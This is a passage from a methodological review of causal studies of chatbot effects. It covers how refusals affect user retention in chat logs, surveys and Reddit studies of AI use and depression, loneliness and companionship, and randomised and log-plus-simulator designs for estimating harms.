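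Kireyev applied the 12-point limit before allowing for repeated users, which widens the intervals. With the wider intervals, four of the 13 groups would fail the limit, including the two with the largest losses. The estimated loss shrinks from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points across successive versions of GPT-4, but these estimates do not yet show that newer versions drove away fewer users. The difference between the first and last figures has a standard error of about 6 points, and the versions served different users at different times.

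### Similar prompts are not identical prompts

The argument about the sampler applies to identical prompts, but AIPW uses the whole group, and most refusals have no identical counterpart. Kireyev accepts matched pairs of prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where identical texts score 1. Even at that threshold, there were only 61 pairs for Vicuna-13b's 537 refusals and 739 pairs for the 2,613 refusals in the GPT-3.5-turbo group. In 455 of those 739 pairs, the prompts were almost word for word the same.

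In one Vicuna-13b pair with a similarity of 0.90, the model refused to supply something bad to say "when cursing at neighbors" but complied with a request for something harmful to say while destroying a house. Either the sampler or the wording may have caused the difference. If it was the wording, the people who chose each wording may also differ in how likely they were to continue.

This kind of confounding can be large. Suppose an embedding cannot distinguish between two equally common kinds of prompt. The model refuses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Whatever the reply, 40% of users who send the first kind write again, as do 20% of those who send the second. Then 23% of refused users write again, compared with 33% of the others. The analyst would report a loss of 9.5 points, close to the estimate for the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo, even though refusals had no effect and the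 sampler decided each one at random given the prompt.

Kireyev acknowledges that the study assumes no such confounding, and names a possible source: jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The model may react to signs of a jailbreak that the embedding misses.

Even when a prompt is repeated, AIPW uses fitted propensities rather than that prompt's own refusal rate. The model refused the hypnosis prompt nine times out of ten, but the fitted propensities for the two conversations described above are 0.56 and 0.50, because the propensity model also learns from similar prompts. If the true chance of refusal is 0.9, the compliant conversation should contribute about +20 instead of +2.24. This is only one prompt, and nine refusals out of ten could be partly luck, but a smooth prediction can miss a large difference between one prompt and similar ones.

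Restricting the matched pairs to prompts that are almost word for word the same brings the study closest to the experiment it describes. Kireyev did this for the three largest WildChat groups that had extra risky prompts:

| Group | AIPW | Near-identical prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.7 (−13.9 to −9.6) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.3 (−7.2 to 0.6) |
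| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) | 4.1 (−0.6 to 8.9) |

Only the November 2023 group still shows a clear effect. The smaller estimates do not prove that AIPW is biased, because prompts that people send repeatedly may differ from the rest. Many are jailbreaks copied from the internet. Zhao and colleagues found one such prompt 3,903 times in WildChat, sent by only 211 users.

The intervals for near-identical prompts are also too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent. Before the restriction to near-identical prompts, both conversations came from the same IP address in 77–84% of the matched pairs. Allowing for repeated users made the AIPW interval for the November 2023 group about five times as wide. If the interval for near-identical prompts widened as much, its upper end would be close to zero.

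### Four estimators with one shared assumption

Kireyev checks the AIPW estimates against three alternatives. One applies AIPW only to conversations with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Another uses the matched pairs in the table above. The last matches conversations on the moderation score alone, which is much cruder. For example, it pairs a request for Python code "to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

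AIPW differs from the trimmed version by a median of 1.0 point and from the matched pairs by a median of 1.2 points. But in four of the 13 groups, the matched pairs differ from AIPW by 5.5 to 13.2 points. For Koala-13b, the two methods reduce a raw gap of 21 points to losses of 3 and 11 points, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the method. Matching on the score alone typically differs from AIPW by 4.4 points, and Kireyev agrees that it exaggerates the losses.

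All four methods assume there is no hidden confounding, so even close agreement among them would not be evidence against it. In the Windows study, five methods that made the same assumption agreed on a wrong estimate.

Kireyev also reports Γ, the factor by which a hidden confounder would have to change the odds of refusal within matched pairs to make a result non-significant. It exceeds 3 in six of the 13 groups and reaches 6.3 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. (The two kinds of prompt in the invented example differ ninefold in their odds of refusal, so even that value would not rule them out.)

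Two of these six groups, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, have AIPW intervals that include zero. Their Γ can still be high because Kireyev calculated it from a different estimator, matching on the moderation score alone, which gives losses of 16 and 13 points where AIPW gives 3 and 1. The high Γ means that only a strong confounder could erase the matching losses, but those losses are probably exaggerated.

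Other checks give more support to the main result. In the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo group, the refusal rate rose from 8% to 25% in four months, so a change in who was using the service could have biased the estimate. Adding the date to the covariates changed the estimate by only 0.1 points. When WildGuard supplied all the labels, six of the seven significant losses remained significant, though those intervals did not account for repeated users. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose loss fell from 7.1 to 1.8 points.

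### Predictable refusals are the hardest to study

If a model always refuses a prompt, its logs contain nothing to compare those refusals with. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and nearly half of its conversations had a fitted propensity above 0.9. AIPW estimates a loss of 24.5 points, but the interval, from 12.9 to 36.1, is too wide for Kireyev to include the estimate in the main results. Trimming extreme propensities reduces the estimated loss to 18.0 points. For Claude-1, which refused 49%, trimming reduces it from 25.1 to 12.6 points. Kireyev notes that the models an operator most wants to study may be the ones whose logs contain the least useful variation.

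Refusals were fairly predictable in the WildChat groups too. If we pick one refused and one non-refused conversation at random from any of the nine groups in the table, the propensity model gives the refused one the higher propensity 88–95% of the time. Whether a conversation was refused therefore depended much more on the prompt than on the sampler.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the sampler's contribution directly by sending 876 harmful prompts repeatedly to four small open models. A labelling model classed each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. At the sampling temperature that WildChat used, only 13–24% of prompts got different labels across five attempts, and some of these differences came from the labelling model rather than the replies.

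The variation was also concentrated in certain topics. Fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label for 89% of the copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A log of such models would contain many natural experiments on requests for song lyrics, but very few on the conversations where a developer would worry most about harm.

The tone of a model's replies to the same prompt may vary more than its decision to refuse does, which would help an analyst study warm replies. But near-identical prompts are common in these logs partly because people copy jailbreaks. People in distress usually describe their situation in their own words, so an analyst would rarely find two identical messages of which only one got a warm reply.

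## Surveys and social-media studies of AI use and mental health

A public chat log can show whether a user sent another message, but not whether the user became depressed. Surveys can ask people about depression directly, but they measure exposure to AI more crudely, usually as how often someone uses it. People choose how often to use AI, sometimes because of how they feel.

### Two studies by one team

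*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32% scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural location, daily users had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more (95% interval 15% to 46%), which the researchers round to 30%.

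On average, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher (0.55 to 1.62) than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37).

The survey asked about AI use and symptoms at the same time, so it can't show which came first. As Perlis and colleagues acknowledge, depression may lead people to use AI more, or something else may lead to both. A fairly weak confounder would be enough to explain the association, since the E-value is only about 1.7. For example, if people with a history of depression were three times as likely as others to reach the threshold now, and made up 34% of daily users and 20% of everyone else, that alone would make daily users' odds about 29% higher.

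A larger sample would not rule out confounding. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about health had 46% higher odds of screening positive for depression and 52% higher odds for anxiety. People often ask about their health because they feel unwell, so I would expect some association even if the AI's answers had no effect.

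### Emulating a trial

A few months after their survey appeared, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, which used a different method, target trial emulation. In this method, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could. It specifies who is eligible, what each group should do, how the researchers would assign people to groups, when follow-up starts, what they would measure, and how they would analyse it. They then match each part as closely as existing data allow.

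For example, *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* describes a trial that would randomly assign Australians aged 70 or over to eat either a lot of ultra-processed food or a little. The researchers emulated this trial with data from an existing long-term study. In a sensitivity analysis, they left out people who already had depressive symptoms at the start.

Writing a protocol helps researchers avoid timing mistakes because they have to choose a single moment when eligibility, exposure and follow-up all begin. But a protocol can't randomly assign exposure, so researchers emulating a trial still have to assume unconfoundedness.

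In the AI study, 19,099 adults reported their AI use at baseline, and 3,109 of them returned for follow-up. The change in PHQ-9 scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among the others, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Survey | Emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | April to May 2025 | June 2024 to January 2025 |
| Timing | AI use and symptoms together | AI use first, symptoms later |
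| Baseline symptoms | Not measured | Outcome is the change since baseline |
| Frequent use | Every day, or several times a day | Several times a week or more |
| Compared with | Never (scores), less than daily (odds) | Less often or never |
| Estimator | Survey-weighted regression | Weighted comparison, plus causal forests for subgroups |
| Difference in PHQ-9 | 1.08 and 0.86 points | −0.18 points |

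### Do the two results conflict?

The emulated trial's interval has an upper end of 0.59, which is below both of the survey's estimates (1.08 and 0.86) but above the lower ends of their intervals (0.55 and 0.35). If we treat the studies as independent, the gap between the survey's 1.08 and the trial's −0.18 is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But they compared different groups. In the survey, 3,984 people used AI several times a week or more, and 46% of them did not use it daily. If that 46% were no more depressed than people who never used AI, the average excess across all 3,984 would be about 0.5 points, within the emulated trial's interval. The looser definition of frequent use could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

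Perlis and colleagues favour another explanation, that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding" (quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*). This is plausible, because measuring the change since baseline removes stable differences between people, including long-standing depression.

It could also remove a real effect. The ideal trial would start some people on AI at time zero, but the frequent users in this study were already using it. If heavy use had made someone depressed in their first few months of use, before the baseline survey, their depression score might not have risen further.

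Drop-out is a more serious problem, since about five in six participants did not return. Suppose frequent use makes 10% of frequent users worse by 10 points and has no effect on the others, so the true average effect is 1 point. If the people it harmed were half as likely to return as the others, they would make up only 5.3% of the frequent users at follow-up, and the estimate would be about 0.5 points, again inside the interval. Weighting can correct for this only to the extent that recorded traits explain who returned.

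### Why a null average leaves room for harm

Even with complete follow-up, an average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. A rise of 10 points can take someone from no symptoms to moderate depression. If frequent use caused that rise in 5% of frequent users, the average would rise by only 0.5 points. It would not rise at all if half of frequent users also improved by 1 point.

Perlis and colleagues looked for such differences with causal forests, which use many decision trees to find groups in which the estimated effect is unusually large or small. They found no significant variation (p = 0.81), but this result is weak evidence against harm to a small group. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 470 of them at follow-up, so a vulnerable group making up 5% of them would be only 23 people. A forest can also split people only by traits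 that the survey recorded, so it could not find a group whose vulnerability came from, say, an unrecorded family history of psychosis. The researchers conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most US adults, but that they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

How often people use AI may also be too crude a measure of exposure. *Beyond Frequency* surveyed Chinese university students and found almost no association between frequency of use and depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for help with writing, or for chat and companionship, had more. A measure that combines these uses could hide an effect of any one of them.

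Where a study sets the threshold for AI use also matters. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people. On a measure of distress from psychosis-like experiences, those who had ever used generative AI scored about the same as those who had not (13.9 and 13.1), but those who used it several times a day scored 21.8, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. Like the students' survey, this one is cross-sectional, so the heaviest users may have been distressed before they started. Still, a study that defines frequent use as several times a week would group the heaviest users with many lighter ones.

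### Companion users on Reddit

Social-media posts let researchers follow people for longer and concentrate on those who may be at higher risk. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. The researchers compared each user's posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after.

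The study used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums about films or cute animals. Each person in the general group was given a placebo date, and these dates were chosen to have the same distribution as the Replika users' dates.

To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from their Reddit activity, their use of the 500 most common words, the psychological categories of the words they used, and how often their earlier posts expressed depression, loneliness and similar states. They sorted people into 100 strata by this probability and kept the 70 that had enough people in each group, which left 1,984 Replika users. The largest remaining difference between the groups in any covariate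 was 0.23 standard deviations, just under the study's limit of 0.25. Many researchers use a stricter limit of 0.1.

Finally, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. The table shows the extra change in the share of posts that classifiers flagged, in percentage points:

| Language in posts | Chatbot forums | Voice-assistant forums | General forums |
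|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal ideation | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine increases are statistically significant. Replika users also began writing more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues consider a possible benefit.

Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between people, even unrecorded ones. It assumes that without Replika, the groups' language would have changed in the same way. Yuan and colleagues report that the trends before the first post support this assumption, but something may have happened just before people turned to a companion. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and created a chatbot girlfriend with a similar persona. A bereavement like this would probably increase expressions of loneliness for months, even without a chatbot. If it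 happened a few weeks before the first post, it would have little effect on the previous year's averages, which the researchers used for matching.

Another problem is that the study measured language across each user's whole Reddit timeline, which by definition includes posts in Replika forums only after the user starts posting there. A classifier may label a post as lonely when it praises a Replika for easing loneliness. Suppose 5% of a user's later posts are in Replika forums, and the classifier flags those posts 12 percentage points more often than others. The measured share of lonely posts would then rise by 0.6 points, as much as the study found, even if the user felt no lonelier. Excluding posts in Replika forums from the outcome would be a simple way to check for this.

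The date of a first post also doesn't show when someone started using Replika. Some people may have used it for months before they posted, in which case part of the effect falls in the "before" year. Others may have posted only when something went wrong.

These results cover only people who chose to post. Replika had about 30 million users by 2024, so the 3,451 in the study are roughly one in 8,700. The study misses people who use a companion contentedly and never mention it, as well as people who became too unwell to post. This could bias the comparison in the same way as the selective chat logs discussed earlier.

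### Simulated conversations about delusions

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) also matched Reddit users, but they did not study anyone's real use of AI. The users' posts date from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. One group consisted of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The other group came from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

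The researchers matched the groups on number of posts, 74 measures of word use and an embedding of what each person wrote. They used six propensity strata, which contained all 1,166 people in the first group and 18,596 in the second. The average difference in covariates fell from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations.

A small language model then imitated these users, using five of each person's posts as examples. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. A classifier scored the simulated user's language from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts in the delusion-related forums. With GPT-5, the score rose over the conversation in the first group (a slope of 0.021) and fell slightly in the second (−0.013). The other two models gave similar results.

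The comparison between groups does not show that AI caused the rise, because the "treatment" is a history of delusion-related posts and both groups talked to an AI. To find out what the AI contributed, the researchers would need to have the same simulated users talk to a person or keep writing on their own. A language model that imitates someone based on five posts about unreality might drift further into that subject whatever replies it gets. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation itself may have influenced the results, and that the score may partly reflect topic.

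Another comparison in the study isolates the effect of the AI's replies. The researchers repeated the conversations for the first group, but told the AI the score of the user's latest message and asked it to respond accordingly. With GPT-5, the slope changed from 0.021 to −0.019. The researchers made this change to the AI's instructions themselves, so confounding is not a concern. The result shows that the AI's replies can shift a simulated user's language in either direction, but it is unknown whether real people would react the same way.

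### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Randomised studies of real people can avoid many of these problems, but only for the exposure the researchers randomise. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

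People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, after adjustment for their starting levels, age and gender. Although the study was randomised, the researchers did not randomise time spent with the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is observational. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. A bad month might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for that.

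Adjusting for time may have biased the randomised comparison. At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. People who typed for six minutes a day were therefore unusually keen to use it. If people who are becoming lonelier are also keener to use the chatbot, adjusting for time will make voice look better than it is, just as adjusting for a user's later messages can bias the estimated effect of a reply.

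The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did randomise use. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants on the participants' computers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), and those participants also saw more people in person. The study found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being, which fits the null result for depression in the emulated trial.

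So ordinary use can probably make people a little lonelier. But people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, though we might expect them to if each extra minute caused loneliness. (People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.) This gives some reason to doubt a causal reading of the MIT–OpenAI result on time, though this test is imprecise with 625 people. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and all of them had been willing to do so for $40 a week. People who feel unable to stop, who may be most at risk, would probably have refused.

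### What a different estimator could have changed

None of these studies used DML to estimate its main effect:

| Study | Main method | Related to DML? |
|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues, survey | Survey-weighted regression | No |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulated trial | Weighted comparison | Only the causal forests |
| Yuan and colleagues | Propensity strata, difference-in-differences | No |
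| Shimgekar and colleagues | Propensity strata | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Regression on starting levels and daily use | No |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Mixed-effects regression | No |

Causal forests are related because they usually start from the same exposure and outcome residuals as DML.

DML would probably have made little difference in the survey. The regression had only six demographic variables to adjust for, and the raw gap of 1.1 points between daily users and the rest was already close to the adjusted estimates. A more flexible method might have accounted for combinations such as being young and poor, but it could not have adjusted for history of depression, which was missing from the data.

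The Replika study had more to gain from double machine learning, because it adjusted for more than 500 covariates with fewer than 2,000 Replika users in the final sample, and left covariate differences of up to 0.23 standard deviations. AIPW with cross-fitting could have reduced the bias from those differences by also predicting the outcome. The choice of method reversed one result. Compared with people in the chatbot forums, Replika users posted significantly more often in the stratified comparison but significantly less often in the difference-in-differences analysis. Yuan and colleagues call the stratified result an ATE, but they weighted each stratum by its number of Replika users, which gives the ATT.

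The emulated trial would benefit most from a method that handles confounding and drop-out together. *How work hours affect well-being* does this with machine learning for 24,579 adults in New Zealand. It also estimates the effect of a more modest change, working ten hours more or ten hours fewer than people do now. A similar study of AI could estimate the effect of using it somewhat less. Overlap would then be easier to satisfy, since the data may include many people who resemble heavy users but use AI a little less, and few who resemble them but never use it.

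In the MIT–OpenAI study, the choice of covariates matters more than the choice of estimator. Double machine learning could leave the same bias if it used the same covariates, including daily use.

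## Adding experiments, replayed outputs and negative controls to the log

A better estimator can't supply information that nobody recorded, but a developer can often gather more evidence than an outside researcher because it controls the system. It can assign some exposures at random, store the probability of each reply, rerun its models on old prompts, and look for associations that no causal effect could explain.

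### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare language models when users choose for themselves which one to use. Someone who likes short texts may pick a model known for them and also rate its summaries generously, which makes that model look better in the log than it is. Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data:

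- a large log, in which a hidden user state U influences both the choice of model and the outcome
- a small experiment, which assigns models at random and records the outcomes
- a simulator, which reruns any of the models on a stored prompt and returns a fresh output.

Here the exposure A is the model, M is the output it writes, and X is the context, including the prompt. The target is q(x, a), the average outcome if everyone with context x got model a. The theorem states that

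q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over outputs M that the simulator draws from model a in context x

where r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment among people with context x and output m. The experiment provides a rule for scoring outputs, and the simulator provides the outputs to score. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models independently of U.
2. The simulator produces outputs with the same probabilities as the live system, and the experiment covers every kind of output it produces.
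3. A given output has the same effect on a given user in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model. The model affects the outcome only through its output.
4. Once the context and the model are fixed, U has no influence on the output. X must therefore include everything the model reads.
5. The contexts in the experiment are representative of the population of interest.

The proof has four steps. First, random assignment makes U unrelated to the model, and by assumption 4, U is also unrelated to the output. People in the experiment who got different outputs in the same context are therefore comparable, and r is free of confounding. Second, by assumption 3, r would still hold if the developer gave everyone model a. Third, the simulator shows how often model a would write each output, so averaging r over its outputs gives q(x, a). Fourth, under assumption 5, averaging q over the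 contexts gives the model's overall value.

No step uses the outcomes in the log. To see why they would not help, suppose that half of the users who type "I can't sleep" are acutely distressed and half are mildly distressed. The acutely distressed users have an 18% risk of a crisis and the others a 2% risk, whatever reply they get. Users choose between a friendly model, which answers this prompt warmly 80% of the time, and a plain one, which does so 20% of the time. Of the acutely distressed users, 90% choose the friendly model, compared with 50% of the others.

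| Crisis rate for each model | Friendly | Plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison in the log | 12.3% | 4.7% | 7.6 points |
| Simulated outputs, scored from the log | 10.7% | 8.3% | 2.4 points |
| Simulated outputs, scored from the experiment | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In the log, crises follow 11.5% of warm replies and 7.5% of others, because warm replies come mostly from the model that acutely distressed users prefer. A perfect simulator can't correct these rates, and a larger log would only make them more precise. In the experiment, half of the people who get each kind of reply are acutely distressed, so both rates are 10%.

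Even without the simulator, comparing the randomised groups directly would identify the average outcome for each model in the experiment. The simulator lets every outcome inform the estimate for every model, because similar outputs get similar scores whichever model wrote them.

### What the log adds to precision

Once the experiment has removed the confounding, the log can still reduce noise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log. Twenty systems had summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a language model had scored the summaries. The researchers resampled these real summaries to create artificial logs and experiments in 48 settings, which varied in the strength of confounding, the sample sizes and the scoring formula.

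Each method recommended a system for each new article. A method's regret is the average difference in score between the best system and the one it recommended. The last column shows how far, on average, a method's regret exceeded the lowest regret in the same setting.

| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | Fitted together with the experiment, which sets the weights | 2.04 | 4.8% |
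| Log only | Supplies all the outcomes | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Corrected log | Supplies predictions, which the experiment corrects | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Pooled correction | Supplies predictions and helps to fit the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned features | Supplies a summary of the text, but no outcomes | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log helped most when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 logged outcomes, 20 randomised ones and the simpler scoring formula, the pooled fit had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128 for the pooled fit. No method was best in every case. In a second benchmark, on fixes for software bugs, the ranking of methods depended on whether the score measured if a fix worked or how small and focused it was.

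The log-only method's second place offers limited reassurance, because a method can rank the best system first even when its log is biased, whereas a certificate about harm depends on the size of an effect and on whether it is zero. When estimating each system's average score, the log-only method had a typical error of 0.048. A doubly robust correction, similar to the one in AIPW, reduced the error to 0.031 with 800 randomised outcomes. With only 100 randomised outcomes, the correction added so much noise that the error was 0.250, more than double the experiment-only method's 0.109.

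These benchmarks also have an outcome for every output. A developer studying crises would have to learn the scoring rule from an experiment on a few hundred users, who might have no crises.

### Why the theorem stops at one reply

Assumption 4 fails in longer conversations because the user's hidden state affects their next message, which affects the model's next output. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns distressed users to one of two harmless models. Half of the users are acutely distressed and half are mildly distressed, with the same crisis risks as before. After the first reply, 90% of the acutely distressed users and 10% of the mildly distressed users write a distressed message. One model always answers these messages warmly and the other never does.

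Conversations with a warm second reply end in a crisis 16.4% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the others, because the warm second replies went mostly to acutely distressed users. The true crisis rate is 10% for both models, but an analyst who scores outputs with the 16.4% and 7.9% rates would estimate 12.1% for the first model and 7.9% for the second. The theorem's formula therefore fails here, but the experiment is still valid, because comparing the randomised groups directly would give the right answer.

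The simulator also has a problem, because the user's second message in the log responds to the original first reply, and nobody knows what that user would have written after a different reply.

A developer could still apply the theorem to a single reply in the middle of a conversation, but X would have to include the whole conversation before that reply. The experiment would randomise which model writes that reply, and the usual model would write all the others.

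### Randomising the reply and storing the probability

A developer can randomise the reply instead of which model a user gets. The system could write a warm reply and a neutral one, check that both are safe, and pick one at random. If it stores the probability of each choice, the log contains the true propensities.

These probabilities can differ between users. In the invented log of 10,000 conversations, the chatbot is warm in 10% of ordinary conversations, 50% of those with mild distress and 90% of those with acute distress. Suppose it made each choice by a random draw and stored the probability, but the log still does not record acuity. The analyst can count each crisis in inverse proportion to the probability of the reply that the user got:

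| Probability of a warm reply | Crises after a warm reply | Weighted | Crises after another reply | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 162 | 180 | 18 | 180 |
| All | 180 | 280 | 100 | 280 |

The estimated crisis rate is 2.8% with or without warm replies, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Adjusting for topic gave an estimate of 1.5 percentage points. Acuity still influences both warmth and crises, but it influences warmth only through the stored probability. Among conversations with the same probability, the random number alone determines which ones get a warm reply.

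Weighting makes the estimate less precise, largely because 26 of the crises count ten times each. The 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.1 points.

Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* that this kind of estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however complicated the rule that set the probabilities. The analyst can add a cross-fitted outcome model to reduce noise, and even a badly wrong model will not introduce bias. If the probabilities are unknown and a covariate is continuous, no estimator has a comparable guarantee, even if there is no hidden confounder.

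In their hardest simulation, the exposure has no effect, but tiny changes in a single recorded covariate make the probabilities of exposure and of the outcome jump together between 10% and 90%. Weighting by the true probabilities gave a typical error of 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.3 points with 100,000. Methods that did not use the true probabilities did much worse. Text could cause a similar problem, because a small change in wording can greatly change a chatbot's response.

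Aronow and colleagues note that many companies already run systems that assign treatments at random but don't record the probabilities. They would need to store only one probability per case, not the rule that produced it. A developer that didn't store the probabilities could try to estimate them by rerunning the original model many times on each stored prompt and counting the warm replies. This works only if the developer still has the same model version, hidden instructions and sampling settings.

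Randomising the exposure with known probabilities removes its confounding but doesn't fix the log's other faults. For example, if users are more likely to mention a crisis after a warm reply, a randomised experiment will estimate the effect on reported crises, which may differ from the effect on actual crises.

### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised an exposure close to warmth. They added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activations of the model Llama-3.1-70B. By varying the vector's strength, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

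Compared with the two cold versions, the two warm ones had no discernible effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health. But people who talked to the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in AI companionship in future. The most intense version produced less attachment than the moderately warm one, so a log that labels replies only as warm or not could miss this difference.

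The researchers also randomised the topic. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That might mean emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. A comparison with people who had only one conversation favours the second explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group.

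This trial had an ethics board's approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring. Its participants represented the general population, but Kirk and colleagues note that vulnerable users may face more serious harm. A developer who randomised replies to such users would need to exclude any reply it believed to be unsafe, which would remove overlap for some of the most important cases. For example, if an acutely suicidal user must always get the number of a crisis line, the propensity for that reply is 1, and the experiment can't measure the effect of giving the number.

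### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users over some period, and a developer wants to detect a rise to 1.2 in 1,000. With two equal groups, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of users in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.001 and p₁ is 0.0012. The answer is about 431,000 users per group, or 862,000 in total. The developer would expect 431 cases in one group and 517 in the other. For a 90% chance of detecting the rise, it would need about 1.15 million users. A trial with 2,028 participants would expect about two cases.

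Several practical problems increase the number:

- If the developer learns of only half the cases in each group, it needs twice as many users.
- If it cautiously gives the new reply to only 10% of users, it needs about 2.6 million in total, of whom 257,000 get the new reply.
- The formula counts independent users, so a thousand conversations with one person don't replace a thousand people.

A large log would only slightly reduce the number of users required. An outcome model reduces that number in proportion to the variance it explains, and rare harms are hard to predict. In the invented log, acuity explained only 4% of the remaining variance in crises, so knowing it perfectly would reduce the required sample by about 4%.

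If the rise is real, the exposed group in the equal-sized experiment would have about 86 additional cases of harm. The experiment would cause these cases if the warm reply is new. If everyone already gets warm replies, these cases would happen anyway, and giving half of the users neutral replies would prevent about 86 others. The ethical argument for randomising is therefore strongest for a feature that the company has already released to everyone.

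A developer could run the experiment with far fewer people by measuring a more common outcome, such as attachment to the chatbot. But the British trial found effects on attachment and none on emotional health, so a more common outcome can be a poor substitute for the harm itself.

### Negative controls

When an experiment isn't possible, an analyst can test the adjustment on a case where the true effect is known to be zero. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure can't affect, and a negative control exposure is one that can't affect the outcome. If an association remains after the same adjustment as in the main analysis, something other than a causal effect produced it and may also have distorted the main estimate.

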